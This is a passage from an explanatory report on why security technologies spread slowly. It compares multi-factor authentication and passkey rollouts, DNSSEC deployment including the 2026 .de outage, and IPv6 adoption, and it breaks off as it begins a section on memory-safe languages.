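Okta's 70% is higher partly because employers that pay for a specialist sign-in service have already decided to manage logins centrally, and usually have someone whose job is to do it. The figure also counts anyone who used MFA at least once during a month, so it does not mean that MFA protected every sign-in. Of the same workers, 93% still used a password for at least some sign-ins.

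Among Okta's customers, the rate of multi-factor authentication was 87% at technology companies, 52% at retailers and 42% at transport and warehousing firms. Shops and warehouses employ many people who share computers or have no work phone, which may explain part of the gap. Larger organisations had lower rates than smaller ones, whereas small and obscure websites were the last to switch to HTTPS.

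Outside events could speed up adoption. Okta's *Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2024* (2024) describes a 15% rise in MFA use within a few months when the pandemic sent office workers home. Before that, many organisations had asked for a second factor only on their most valuable systems.

Consumers started from a much lower base. *Large-Scale-Exploit of GitHub Repository Metadata and Preventive Measures* (2019) cites a January 2018 press report that over 90% of Gmail users had not turned on two-factor login, years after Google first offered it. Passkeys are easier to use, and Patel says that hundreds of millions of people now sign in with them by default. But *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026), which uses data from the password manager Dashlane, reports that growth is still too slow for wide adoption. *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication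 option lag behind availability* (McConvey, 2026) reports that most services that offer passkeys still treat them as a secondary option.

Lack of awareness does not seem to be the main obstacle. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* that 87% of security professionals in a survey for Okta and the key maker Yubico knew about passkeys, yet 43% still logged in to work with a password. In another survey, nearly a quarter of security professionals said MFA was optional at their company, according to Sataua (2026) in *‘The gap was not the awareness’*.

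### Adoption where somebody required it

"Voluntary" in the Microsoft figures means that Microsoft let its customers decide whether to use MFA. Many of them then required it for their staff. In the cases below, the provider itself turned MFA on or blocked sign-ins without it.

#### Google and GitHub

In October 2021 Google said it would turn on two-step login for another 150 million people by the end of the year and require it of two million YouTube creators. It chose accounts that were already set up for the change, for instance with a working phone number. In February 2022 Google announced that it had done both and that break-ins among these users had fallen by half. That is far short of 99%, but these accounts already had more protection than a password alone, because Google asked for extra proof when a sign-in looked suspicious. The figure is also a before-and-after comparison with no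 control group.

In May 2022, GitHub, the website where most open-source programmers keep their code, announced that everyone who contributed code would need two-factor login by the end of 2023. About 16.5% of its active users had it at the time. GitHub phased in the rule by groups from March 2023, giving each person 45 days to comply before restricting access. By its own count, about 95% of the contributors it required to enrol during 2023 did so. That figure leaves out everyone GitHub had not yet required to enrol, so it is not directly comparable with the 16.5%. Even so, it seems unlikely that persuasion alone would have closed such a large gap in under two years.

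#### Administrators and Microsoft's own staff

Okta made MFA compulsory in 2024 for its customers' administrators, who control everyone else's access. Liu reports that all of these administrators were using it by August 2025.

Microsoft tried a softer approach before requiring MFA. In November 2023, after years of low uptake, it began automatically enrolling customers in sign-in policies that it managed for them (Biometric Update, *Microsoft introduces new authentication recommendation engine for Entra*). Only organisations with certain paid licences were eligible. In August 2024, Microsoft announced that MFA would become mandatory for signing in to Azure, its cloud computing platform. It promised customers 60 days' notice and offered more time to those with complex systems or technical obstacles.

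Microsoft began requiring multi-factor authentication on the web pages that administrators use to manage Azure and Entra in October 2024, according to Cyber magazine's *Microsoft’s Progress on Its Secure Future Initiative* (2026). By March 2025, about seven months after the announcement, the requirement covered 100% of customer organisations. Command-line tools and other programs that change Azure resources were harder because companies had built automated processes around ordinary user accounts, so Microsoft began enforcing the rule there only in October 2025, and gradually. The 100% figure for the first phase counts organisations where the rule was in force. It does not measure break-ins and leaves out the much larger number of employees who never open an administrator's page.

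Microsoft was stricter with its own workforce. It launched a company-wide security programme in November 2023, following a Chinese state-backed intrusion that July. By April 2025, 92% of employees' everyday work accounts used phishing-resistant MFA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reports 92% Adoption Rate for Phishing-Resistant MFA Among Corporate Users*. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) gives 99.6% of employees and devices, and its *Securing our future* (2026) gives 99.97% of user-device pairs. The three percentages are of different totals, but by any of them Microsoft nearly completed the rollout in under three years. Among Okta's customers, where each employer decided for itself, the share of workers using phishing-resistant methods rose from 8.6% to 14.0% in the year to January 2025.

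All these groups were unusually easy to move to multi-factor authentication. A programmer locked out of GitHub or an employee locked out of email has a strong reason to spend ten minutes registering a phone, and an employer can hand out hardware keys. Someone with a half-forgotten shopping account may abandon it instead. The figures are therefore good evidence that a requirement works on people who need the service and have support, but weak evidence about consumers in general.

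#### Microsoft's move to passkeys

The largest current test began on 13 July 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that it would make passkeys the default in Entra ID and stop delivering text and voice codes. Since 1 September, it has been enabling passkeys for people who could use those codes and prompting them to register one at sign-in. Users can skip the prompt at first, according to Microsoft's notice to administrators. On 1 February 2027, the codes will end for most users, and anyone whose only second factor is a text or a call will then have to register a passkey before they can sign in.

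*Passkeys by default and retirement of Microsoft-provided SMS and voice authentication* (2026) describes a temporary opt-out that lets organisations delay the automatic prompts until February. Those with a regulatory or technical need for codes can keep them by hiring a telecoms supplier and paying for the messages themselves. The dates apply only to Microsoft's public cloud, and its other cloud services will follow separately.

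The July announcement set the same February 2027 deadline for everyone. By late September, Microsoft (2026) had extended it to 1 July 2027 for outside users and "Global Administrators". Allowing Global Administrators five more months of text codes is a real concession, because they hold the most powerful accounts in an organisation. Nair (2026), in *Microsoft Entra ID SMS And Voice Authentication Retirement*, found that the February deadline still applied to everyone else as of 30 November.

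It is too early to measure the result. When passkeys became the default, Microsoft still required new users to set up a different second factor before they could register a passkey. Microsoft's *Users can register a passkey or passwordless sign-in* (2026) dates the start of the fix to November 2026, two months after the default changed.

### What it costs

Multi-factor authentication can lock people out of their own accounts when they lose their phones. Patel lists training, usability problems and lost productivity among the costs that organisations face, and says many customers expect more helpdesk calls when they introduce a new method. Forrester's *Microsoft Makes Passkeys Default* advises companies to plan for device compatibility and account recovery before they switch to passkeys, and to find out which business processes still depend on codes.

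Multi-factor authentication seems to be a modest burden for most office workers. *Get a Free Item Pack with Every Activation!* (2019) describes surveys at a university that made two-factor login compulsory for employees, most of whom found it a bit annoying but easy. Passkeys may even save effort. Patel reports that 95% of passkey sign-ins to Microsoft's consumer services succeed, compared with 30% for older methods. That comparison probably overstates the advantage of passkeys, since the failures with older methods could include attackers' wrong password guesses, and early passkey users may be more comfortable with technology.

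Multi-factor authentication is a heavier burden for frontline workers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your frontline workers have a workaround for that MFA prompt*, reports a survey in which awkward sign-ins led these workers to share credentials. An employer could therefore report full adoption even when several people use the same login.

### How attackers have adjusted

Most attackers have not needed to adjust to MFA. In data from April to June 2025, Microsoft (2025) found that more than 97% of attacks on identities were password guesses. Theft of session tokens by malicious software made up 2.4%, and adversary-in-the-middle attacks made up 0.24%. Guessing remains worthwhile because about half of accounts lack MFA. These shares count attempts, and a program can make millions of guesses with little effort, so the rarer methods probably account for a larger share of successful break-ins than of attempts.

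Attackers have found several ways into accounts that have MFA. Some already know the password and send repeated approval requests until the tired owner approves one. Others trick people into granting a malicious app access to their account, and that access can continue after a password change. Criminals can also rent services that relay codes. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* reports that phishing volume from one such service, Tycoon2FA, fell by 54% between December 2025 and January 2026. The drop followed Microsoft's action against a supplier that many Tycoon2FA customers used, though the holiday season may also have contributed.

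AI has made the first step of such attacks easier. In its July 2026 announcement, Microsoft gave AI-assisted phishing as a reason for dropping text codes, citing campaigns in which up to 54% of recipients clicked the link, compared with about 12% for traditional ones. A passkey makes the click much less dangerous, because the fake page cannot obtain a usable signature. It does not stop malicious software on the victim's computer from copying the session token after a genuine sign-in, or a caller from persuading the helpdesk to reset the account. Microsoft also reports that attackers are turning to the accounts that apps and scripts use to reach cloud systems. These accounts often have broad permissions, and they cannot require a fingerprint because no person signs in to them.

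## Why is DNSSEC still rare on most domains?

A browser looks up a site's address in the Domain Name System (DNS) through a resolver, a server usually run by the user's internet provider. DNS is spread across many servers in a hierarchy. The root, at the top, lists the servers for top-level domains such as .com and .de. An organisation called a registry runs each top-level domain and lists the servers for the names under it. Those servers hold the sites' addresses, and many domain owners pay a DNS operator such as GoDaddy or Cloudflare to run them. The resolver stores each answer for a while to reply faster next time.

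The original design of DNS gave resolvers no way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one. *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), an essay from APNIC, the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, traces the concern to 1990, when a researcher reported that an attacker could insert a false address into a resolver's stored answers. Everyone using that resolver would then go to the attacker's machine without noticing. DNSSEC adds signatures that let the resolver detect the forgery.

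### How a signed lookup works

Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley (2026), in *When DNSSEC goes wrong*, describe how the signatures link up. For a site at example.de, the process runs as follows:

1. The site's DNS operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, signs the site's records with the private key and publishes the public one.
2. The .de registry publishes a fingerprint of that public key and signs the fingerprint with its own key. The root does the same for the registry's key.
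3. When someone looks up example.de, the resolver starts from the root's public key, which came with its software. It uses this key to check the root's signature on the fingerprint of the .de key.
4. It fetches the .de key, compares it with the fingerprint, and uses it to check the signature on the fingerprint of example.de's key.
5. It fetches example.de's key, compares that too, and checks the signature on the address.

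If any check fails, the resolver must return an error instead of the address. DNSSEC does not hide the lookup from anyone. Most phones and computers also rely on the resolver to do the checking, so an attacker between the device and the resolver can still forge the reply.

DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the owner has signed the domain and the user's resolver checks signatures. An owner who signs before most resolvers check signatures protects few visitors, and an internet provider that starts checking while few domains are signed protects its customers on few sites. *The Excruciating Slow Rise of DNSSEC* quotes Roy Arends, a technologist at ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, as saying that "if nothing is signed, ISPs will never start validating". Browsers also gain little, since they usually cannot tell whether the resolver checked the signature and so have to verify the site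 themselves.

### Thirty years of slow growth

The internet's standards body published the first DNSSEC specification in January 1997 and the stable version in 2005, but hardly anyone deployed it. DNSSEC got its strongest push in 2008, when the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious new way to poison resolvers' stored answers. But software makers had a quicker fix. They added randomness to each query so that an outsider could not easily guess a valid reply. That did nothing against an attacker who could see the query, but it made the problem less urgent. ICANN and its partners signed the DNS root in 2010, which finally let resolvers follow signatures down from it.

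By 2023, 92% of top-level domains were signed, according to APNIC. But APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that just 7% of the domains under them had secure delegation in 2025, meaning the registry held a fingerprint for them. *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues, 2025) found a slightly lower share in a scan of 287.6 million domains. The scan's lists were incomplete for some large country domains, including the heavily signed .nl, which may explain the difference.

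| What the share counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users whose resolvers check signatures | 2025 | 36% | APNIC |
| Domains with secure delegation | 2025 | 7% | APNIC |
| Scanned domains with valid signatures | 2025 | 5.5% | Misell and colleagues |
| A million popular domains with valid signatures | 2024 | 9.4% | APNIC |
| Lookups at Cloudflare's public resolver that were for signed names | 2024 | 3.2% | APNIC |

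DNSSEC protected an estimated 1% or so of lookups, based on multiplying the share of lookups that were for signed names by the third of users whose resolvers checked signatures in 2024. Adoption looks lower when measured by lookups than by domains, because the busiest names, including google.com, amazon.com and microsoft.com, are unsigned. The opposite was true of HTTPS, where measuring by use made adoption look higher than counting sites did.

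Misell and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found signatures on 0.6–1.0% of domains. If the two studies are comparable, the share has risen by about 0.6 percentage points a year. At that pace, going from 10% to 90% would take more than 130 years. The log-odds formula gives only 16 to 20 years from the same data, because it assumes that growth will speed up. With the share still below 10%, the data cannot show which estimate is more accurate.

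Checking has spread further because a few companies can switch it on for millions of people. In 2023, about 30% of users had resolvers that checked, and roughly half of those users relied on the public resolvers run by Google and Cloudflare. Some internet providers have also turned checking on, but others have turned it off, a reversal that almost never happened with HTTPS. Huston's *Some DNSSEC Measurements* lists India and Mongolia among the places where providers turned checking on, bringing it to 60% and 90% of users. Providers in Romania and Portugal turned it off, leaving about 10% of users covered. Altibox in Norway and Telkom in South Africa also turned it off.

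### Manual steps and missing defaults

A domain often involves three companies. The DNS operator holds the keys, the registrar sold the name to its owner, and the registry publishes the fingerprint. If the operator and the registrar are different companies, the owner has to copy the fingerprint from one website to the other, and the registrar then passes it to the registry. They have to repeat this whenever the key behind the fingerprint changes. To make this less frequent, most operators use a second key for everyday signing, which they can replace without involving the registry. *DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Record Automation* (2024), a report by ICANN's security advisers, identifies handling fingerprints as an obstacle to deployment.

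The scan suggests that this step directly explains only a small part of the shortfall. Misell and colleagues found 3.1 million domains, or 1.1%, that had signatures but no fingerprint at the registry. Some of their owners had stopped halfway. Others had turned DNSSEC off on purpose, as with 37% of such domains at Cloudflare, which leaves the signatures in place. Even if all these owners finished the setup, the signed share would rise only from 5.5% to 6.6%. The manual work may discourage many more owners from starting, but the scan could not measure that.

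Defaults seem to matter more. Seven of the twenty largest operators did not offer DNSSEC, and Misell and colleagues attribute low rates at most of the others to treating it as an advanced or paid feature. GoDaddy, the largest, had signed 0.2% of its 56 million domains in the scan. If it signed them all, the share of signed domains across the whole scan would rise to about 25%. OVH and the former Google Domains turned DNSSEC on by default and reached 44% and 45%. Together they ran about 4% of the scanned domains but accounted for more than a third of the signed ones. Misell and colleagues attribute the remaining gap at these two operators to owners who consider DNSSEC a liability and switch it off.

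### The price of a mistake

Domain owners have some reason to be wary of DNSSEC. If a signature is wrong, resolvers that check signatures treat the domain as forged, and their users can't reach it. The scan found one domain that failed the checks for every 25 that passed.

A mistake at a registry affects far more people. On 5 May 2026 DENIC, the registry for Germany's 17.9 million .de domains (Murphy, 2026, *DNSSEC claims another registry victim*), made a routine change of its everyday signing key. DENIC's *Final Report* (2026) explains that its software should have created one key and loaded it into three signing devices. Instead it created a different key for each device and published only one of them, so about two thirds of the signatures were invalid. DENIC had tested the software with a single device, where the error could not appear. Its monitoring tools detected the invalid signatures,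 but the alerts were not handled correctly and nobody intervened in time.

For about three hours, many people could not reach .de sites, including those on domains that had never used DNSSEC. A registry has to sign a statement that such a domain has no fingerprint, because otherwise an attacker could pass off a signed domain as an unsigned one. Those statements were now invalid too. Cloudflare reduced the impact by serving old stored answers, and after nearly three hours it stopped checking .de signatures. Neuteboom and colleagues, who work at Cloudflare, defend this as a deliberate trade-off, because the fault was public and refusing to answer protected nobody.

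Resolvers that did not check signatures worked normally throughout, so an internet provider that had invested in DNSSEC gave its customers worse service that evening than one that had ignored it. Critics point to many earlier failures, which IANIX's *Major DNSSEC Outages and Validation Failures* lists. Arends objects that the list gives no causes and leaves out the many DNS outages that had nothing to do with DNSSEC. That is a fair objection to using the list to compare reliability, but a provider deciding whether to add signature checking will still care mainly about the extra failures it brings.

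### Is DNSSEC still worth deploying?

The main argument for giving up on DNSSEC is that HTTPS already protects web users from forged DNS answers. If a forged answer sends a browser to the wrong machine, that machine cannot present a valid certificate for the site's name, and the browser warns the user. *Against DNSSEC* (Ptacek and Ptacek, 2015) concluded that DNSSEC "adds nothing" where a site has set up encryption properly. APNIC's 2024 essay also makes an economic argument. A site that adopts HTTPS gets the benefit itself, whereas DNSSEC imposes costs on registries, operators and resolvers that get little in return. Signatures also make replies larger, which can force a slower connection. The essay concludes that DNSSEC in its current form is "just not going anywhere", but it expresses reluctance to abandon the aim and raises the question of how engineers could redesign DNSSEC.

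Defenders of DNSSEC answer that HTTPS depends on DNS. Before a certificate authority issues a certificate, it usually looks up the domain to check that the applicant controls it. An attacker who forges the answer to that lookup could obtain a genuine certificate for someone else's site, and browsers would accept the attacker's copy of the site. Since March 2026, industry rules have required certificate authorities to check DNSSEC signatures on these lookups where a domain has them. Owners therefore have a reason to sign their domains even if their visitors' resolvers don't check signatures. DNSSEC can also protect email delivery, where browser warnings don't help.

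The two sides also disagree about how much the threat matters. Dave Taylor, replying to APNIC's essay, wrote that criminals do just as well with or without DNSSEC, so defenders have little reason to bother. Arends thinks people should assume that attackers will exploit anything without cryptographic protection. Neither offers a count of attacks that DNSSEC would have stopped, which would do more to settle the disagreement than another adoption figure.

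Jantzen, who works for the DNS operator deSEC and wants to save DNSSEC, partly blames its bad reputation. Arends recalls engineers who left conferences keen to deploy it, but whose managers then read hostile posts online and backed away. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* (2026) puts more weight on the endless maintenance. It reports a check of 905 domains, in which 34% of domains belonging to governments outside the US mandate were signed, compared with 20% for large cloud companies and 3% for sports brands. Cloud companies have plenty of skilled engineers, so a lack of expertise cannot be the whole explanation. However, the samples were small and hand-picked, and they provide little evidence of why each organisation chose as it did.

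Both camps of supporters favour automation, and the latest change of the root key offers some evidence for it. According to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026), ICANN published a new root key in January 2025. Resolver software can adopt such a key automatically after seeing it for 30 days, and most of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted it by mid-February. Changes that need separate decisions by operators, registrars and registries have gone much more slowly. APNIC's *DNSSEC* (2020) reports that one new signing algorithm took over four and a half years after standardisation to reach its first 100,000 domains across five top-level domains. The big increases came when large operators switched all their customers at once.

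### What the most successful registries did

By early 2023, about 60% of domains under the Dutch .nl had DNSSEC, as did more than half of those under the Czech, Norwegian and Swedish country domains. The rate under .com was 4.3%.

Several European registries offer discounts for signed domains. Sweden's takes 10 kronor a year off the price, the .eu registry €0.12, and the Swiss registry one franc. The Dutch registry also used financial incentives. An individual owner would hardly notice the discount, but a registrar with 100,000 Swiss domains could save 100,000 francs a year by signing them all. Misell and colleagues found that six of the twenty operators with the most domains set up for automatic fingerprint updates were Swiss, and they think the discount is the likely reason.

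Some registries, including the Swiss, Czech and Swedish ones, now also update the fingerprint automatically. The operator publishes the new fingerprint in the domain's own records, signed with the old key, and the registry collects it. A domain being signed for the first time has no old key, so under a 2024 standard the operator publishes a copy under one of its own domains that already has valid signatures.

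Discounts explain the Dutch, Czech, Norwegian and Swedish rates better than this latest form of automation does, because all four had passed 50% before the 2024 standard existed. A less secure method of automatic setup dates from 2017 and may have helped in some places. Countries also differ in other ways. In Sweden, for example, 85% of users have resolvers that check DNSSEC signatures, so an owner who signs a domain there immediately protects most local visitors.

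### What holds back .com

Country registries can adopt DNSSEC automation on their own, but registries for generic top-level domains, such as .com and .org, need ICANN's approval. The .com registry alone has 159.4 million domains, or 42% of the world's total. In August 2024 ICANN's security advisers recommended automation and, according to ICANN, suggested a fast-track approval process. They also asked for operational guidance, because the country registries had each handled the details differently.

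Sheng and Thomassen's *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation* supplied that guidance in 2026. It recommends that registries reject any update that would make a domain fail its checks. For a few days after each change, registries should also tell resolvers to store the fingerprint for only 5 to 15 minutes, so that an owner can quickly undo a mistake. ICANN's approval was still pending in August 2026.

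Approval would remove a real obstacle, but only about 303,000 domains, 0.1% of those Misell and colleagues scanned, had everything in place except the fingerprint at the registry. Operators would first have to decide to sign the rest of the unsigned domains.

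## Why has IPv6 taken so long to reach half of users?

Every device on the internet needs a numerical address so that replies can be sent to it. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol in use since 1983, has 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion. By 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year, and engineers expected the most popular size of address block to run out in 1994. They gained about a decade by handing out blocks that more closely fitted each network's needs. For the longer term, the internet's standards body chose IPv6 in 1994, whose 128-bit addresses allow about 340 trillion trillion trillion.

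IPv6 changed little from IPv4 except the length of the address, but that made the two incompatible. A computer that has only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv6. *How We Measure* (Huston, 2025) describes a transition in two steps, in which every network and device has to run both protocols before operators can turn IPv4 off. An operator can also run IPv6 alone and put a translator between its network and the IPv4 internet, but it then has to buy and maintain the translator. Either way, the operator pays extra until nearly everyone else has moved to IPv6.

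A network operator gets very little in return for adopting IPv6. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024), an essay by its chief scientist, Huston, calls IPv6 "no faster, no more versatile, no more secure" than IPv4. The main benefit was protection against a future shortage of addresses, and established networks already had plenty. IPv6 is therefore a good test of how quickly operators replace shared infrastructure when the replacement does little for them.

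### A slow start, then growth in bursts

The first complete IPv6 specification appeared in December 1998, but hardly anyone used the protocol for the next twelve years. Software makers and internet providers each had no reason to support it until the other did. The makers of Windows, Mac OS and Linux added support first. Their machines were still on IPv4 networks, so they had to wrap IPv6 packets inside IPv4 ones. One automatic method of doing this failed in 20–30% of attempts and another in about 40%, and people partly blamed IPv6 itself for the failures.

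The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out at the start of 2011, and APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, used up its general supply that April. Mobile operators were also beginning to move from 3G to 4G. Makers of 3G equipment had charged separately for IPv4 and IPv6, so running both cost twice as much, but 4G equipment did not carry the extra charge.

Substantial growth then began. The early readings below come from Huston's essays, including *How Much Longer Is This IPv6 Transition Going to Take?* on CircleID. The Google readings come from Ford's *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (2026).

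| Date | Share of users with IPv6 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.5% | APNIC |
| Start of 2016 | 5% | APNIC |
| Start of 2018 | 17.4% | APNIC |
| April 2022 | about 30% | APNIC |
| 21 June 2025 | 49.56% | Google |
| 28 March 2026 | 50.10% | Google |
| 23 April 2026 | 42% | APNIC |

IPv6 adoption has risen by only about three percentage points a year since 2018, a pace at which going from 10% to 90% would take about 27 years. A forecaster in early 2018 would have had good reason to expect a much shorter time. The log-odds formula, applied to the readings from 2012 and 2018, gives about seven years, close to the figure for HTTPS, and predicts 90% adoption by early 2024.

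The early burst of growth was misleading because it came from so few countries. Huston attributes much of the rise from 5% to 17% to mobile networks in India, and much of the next rise, to 30%, to China. An S-curve fits a technology that spreads because each adopter makes the next one more likely. IPv6 has grown more like a series of separate national projects, so rapid growth in one country was a poor guide to when it would start in another.

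### Why Google and APNIC disagree

Google reports the share of its own users who reach its services over IPv6. APNIC places 25 to 30 million online advertisements a day, each with a small script that tries to fetch an item available only over IPv6. It then calculates a rate for each country and weights it by the country's number of internet users. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) suggests that this weighting explains most of the gap between the two overall figures, since the two sources generally agree about individual countries.

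Suppose two countries have the same number of internet users, and 70% of users in the first have IPv6, compared with 20% in the second. The true average is 45%, but if two thirds of a website's visits come from the first country and the rest from the second, the website's count will be 53%.

Jordi Palet, commenting on APNIC's post, objects that Google's data leave out China and says that including it would probably put the world total above 65%. That looks too high. China's official figure is that 77% of its internet users had IPv6 in December 2025 (宫 2026, *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*). China has roughly a fifth of the world's internet users, so adding them at that rate would lift Google's 50% to about 55%. APNIC's estimate for China was only 54%, and using that rate instead would hardly change the total.

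The share of users is also a poor measure of how much they use IPv6. By the same official count, IPv6 carried only 34% of China's traffic. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann, 2025) argues that researchers should now ask how much and how often people can use IPv6, since earlier studies examined only whether they could.

IPv6 use depends partly on whether websites support it. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that 54% of 5.3 million website hosts supported both IPv4 and IPv6 in August 2026, up from 41% in January 2022. Much of the growth came from hosting companies and content delivery networks that supply IPv6 without requiring a decision from the site's owner, as happened with HTTPS. However, only 30% of about a million highly ranked domains offered their websites over IPv6.

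### How address sharing removed the urgency

The internet ran out of new IPv4 addresses but kept growing because network address translation (NAT) lets many devices share one public address. A home router has one public address, and the phones and laptops behind it have only private ones. When a laptop contacts a website, the router replaces the laptop's address with its own, adds a number that identifies the connection, and uses that number to deliver the reply. Mobile operators do the same with larger machines that serve many customers at once. APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026) estimates that about 30 billion devices share some 3 billion public addresses.

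Address sharing does prevent an outside machine from opening a connection to a device behind a translator, because the translator has no record of where to send the message. That would have been a serious problem on the internet of the 1980s, when any machine might contact any other. By the time addresses ran short, most people used the internet to contact servers, and services that could not work through NAT had died out. Thousands of sites can now share one address too, because a browser sends the site's name when it opens an HTTPS connection.

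Huston attributes the slow transition largely to the need for cooperation. An operator could install NAT without waiting for anyone else and benefit immediately, whereas IPv6 was useful only to the extent that other networks and services had it too. Mobile operators could not avoid the expense of NAT by adopting IPv6, because their customers still needed to reach IPv4 sites. Huston wrote in CircleID that all of them had to share addresses and that IPv6 was "the optional extra".

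Prices for second-hand IPv4 addresses support this account. An address cost just under $10 before 2016 and between $45 and $60 at the end of 2021, when a shortage seemed to be arriving. By January 2026 the average had fallen to about $22, and one large block sold for $9 an address. IPv6 may have contributed to the fall. Most software uses IPv6 when both protocols are available, so each network that adopts it needs fewer IPv4 addresses, leaving more for networks without it.

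Sharing addresses causes problems that the price of an address doesn't reflect, and they don't fall mainly on the operators who would have to pay for IPv6. Readers of Huston's 2024 essay pointed out that websites struggle to tell many customers sharing one address from a malicious program, so they block some customers or make them solve puzzles. One reader also blamed NAT for concentrating the internet in a few large companies, because it keeps people's devices from easily contacting each other directly. Huston partly agreed, but replied that nobody is in charge and that companies respond to what their own customers seem to want.

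### How much longer?

In October 2024, Huston fitted a straight line to APNIC's readings of IPv6 use since January 2020 and extended it until it reached 100%, in late 2045. He assumed only that the forces behind recent growth would stay the same.

A straight-line projection to 100% may be too optimistic. APNIC's data show no growth in the United States since mid-2019, and even the leading countries still have about a quarter of their users left to convert. For the line to hold, growth would have to keep shifting from countries that have stalled to those that have barely started. Even at 100%, operators would still have to turn IPv4 off. However, the projection also cannot account for a tipping point. If IPv6-only services became normal, IPv4 addresses would lose their value and the remaining networks might move quickly.

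APNIC's April 2026 post argues that IPv6 took a long time to reach 50% because thousands of businesses invested on their own schedules. Many providers had spent heavily on IPv4 and wanted a return on that money, while newer companies often found IPv6 cheaper. The post treats this uneven progress as expected, not as evidence of failure. It also disputes the claim that IPv4 works fine, because modern IPv4 networks already depend on layers of translation that are no simpler to run than IPv6.

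This is a fair defence of the operators but a weaker one of the plan, which was to finish the first step before IPv4 addresses ran out. Huston also denies that the industry is merely short-sighted, but he goes further and questions whether the transition still has a purpose. If the internet can run for thirty years without a unique address for every device, it is not obvious why anyone should pay to restore that. For forecasting, whether to call the transition a failure matters less than how long it has taken when, by both accounts, reasonable companies each did what suited them.

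### Why some countries and companies moved first

Ford reports that 73% of users in France reach Google over IPv6, as do 72% in India and 65% in Saudi Arabia, but only 17% in Italy, 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. A shortage of IPv4 addresses explains some of the difference. India has 0.03 IPv4 addresses per person, compared with 4.67 in the United States, and has higher IPv6 adoption. But Italy and Spain have fewer addresses per person than France and much lower adoption. The ranking doesn't follow national wealth either.

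Government support may speed adoption. By APNIC's measure, the share of users in China with IPv6 rose from 32% at the start of 2024 to 54% at the end of 2025, during a national programme with official targets. Brazil reached 60% on 28 October 2026, and Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6* credits two decades of coordinated investment, policy and training.

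The decisive event in India was the commercial launch of a new mobile operator, Reliance Jio, in September 2016. APNIC's *Reliance Jio boosts India past 20% IPv6 capability* (2017), written by a Jio engineer, reports that almost 90% of the operator's 4G subscribers were soon using IPv6. India as a whole went from 1% to 16% during 2016.

Jio had no old network to maintain. It also prepared for years, receiving its first IPv6 addresses in 2011 and testing the network on more than 30,000 employees for nine months before launch. In APNIC's podcast *Taking IPv6 by the horns* (2022), the executive in charge, Mr Nagaraj, said that Jio made IPv6 a condition of purchase and gave suppliers without it a deadline. Many suppliers had seen no reason to fix their IPv6 software until a buyer as large as Jio insisted. Google, Facebook and the content delivery network Akamai supplied 80% of Jio's traffic,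 and all three delivered it over IPv6, so Jio did not need the whole web to adopt the protocol.

The company also faced a shortage that address sharing could not easily solve. It had about 20 million IPv4 addresses for nearly 500 million customers, and Nagaraj called the supply of private addresses the biggest challenge. Operators of large AI systems can now run into the same limit, because big clusters may exhaust their private IPv4 ranges before they run out of computing power or electricity (Mitchell, 2026, *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine*). In November 2026 Google began a preview that lets some clusters run on IPv6 alone.

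Mobile networks also rarely have to wait for customers to replace a router. ARIN's *What drives IPv6 deployment?* (2018) found IPv6 adoption of 94% at T-Mobile USA and 92% at Jio, but 73% at the American cable company Comcast. Comcast's own network was ready, but some homes still had equipment that supported only IPv4. Fixed-line providers need not be slow, though, since BSkyB in Britain had reached 93%.

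### The US government's missed deadline

The US government tried to order the change. *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)* (Vought, 2020), a memo from the White House budget office, told federal agencies to move 20% of their networked equipment to IPv6 alone by the end of fiscal year 2023, 50% a year later and 80% by 30 September 2025. National security systems were exempt. These targets were much more demanding than the measure of adoption used above, because the equipment had to stop using IPv4 altogether. Agencies had already faced deadlines in 2008, 2012 and 2014 for running IPv6 at all, and the memo asked those that had missed the last two to catch up as soon as possible.

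By October 2025 no agency had publicly announced reaching 80%, according to HSToday's *If Not Now, When?*, an opinion piece by a former co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force. The lack of announcements doesn't show how far agencies got, and some may have come close. But any agency that succeeded would have had good reason to announce it, so the piece is probably right that most fell well short.

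The article attributes the delay to old systems, tight budgets, a lack of trained staff and a general fear of disruption. Some products sold as ready for IPv6 could carry the traffic, but the tools for monitoring and securing them were still built for IPv4. Agencies also faced no real penalty for missing the deadline. The budget office left IPv4 working and relied on agencies to give it up, whereas Microsoft could enforce its rule on multi-factor authentication by refusing sign-ins.

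The author argues that the transition is urgent because running both protocols doubles the "attack surface", the set of places where an intruder might get in. That probably overstates the danger, because it counts protocols rather than exploitable flaws. Still, defenders have to configure and watch both, so a half-finished transition can leave a network less secure than it was before. The article proposes new deadlines of 60% by September 2026, 80% by September 2027 and 100% by September 2028, this time with public progress reports and with modernisation money going first to agencies that make progress.

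## How quickly are memory-safe languages replacing C and C++?

A software maker that switches to a memory-safe language benefits straight away, whereas a network gains little from IPv6 until others adopt it too. The main obstacle to switching is the amount of existing code. Most operating systems and browsers are written in C and C++, which give programmers close control of the computer's memory but do little to stop them from misusing it.

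### Memory errors and how Rust prevents them

Suppose a weather program reserves memory for a list of five temperatures, but a programming mistake makes it store a sixth. C does not check the length of the list, so the program may overwrite whatever comes after it in memory, perhaps the day's rainfall. In this case, the mistake only makes the rainfall figure wrong. But if an attacker supplies the data, and the neighbouring memory controls what the program does next, the attacker may be able to take over the program.

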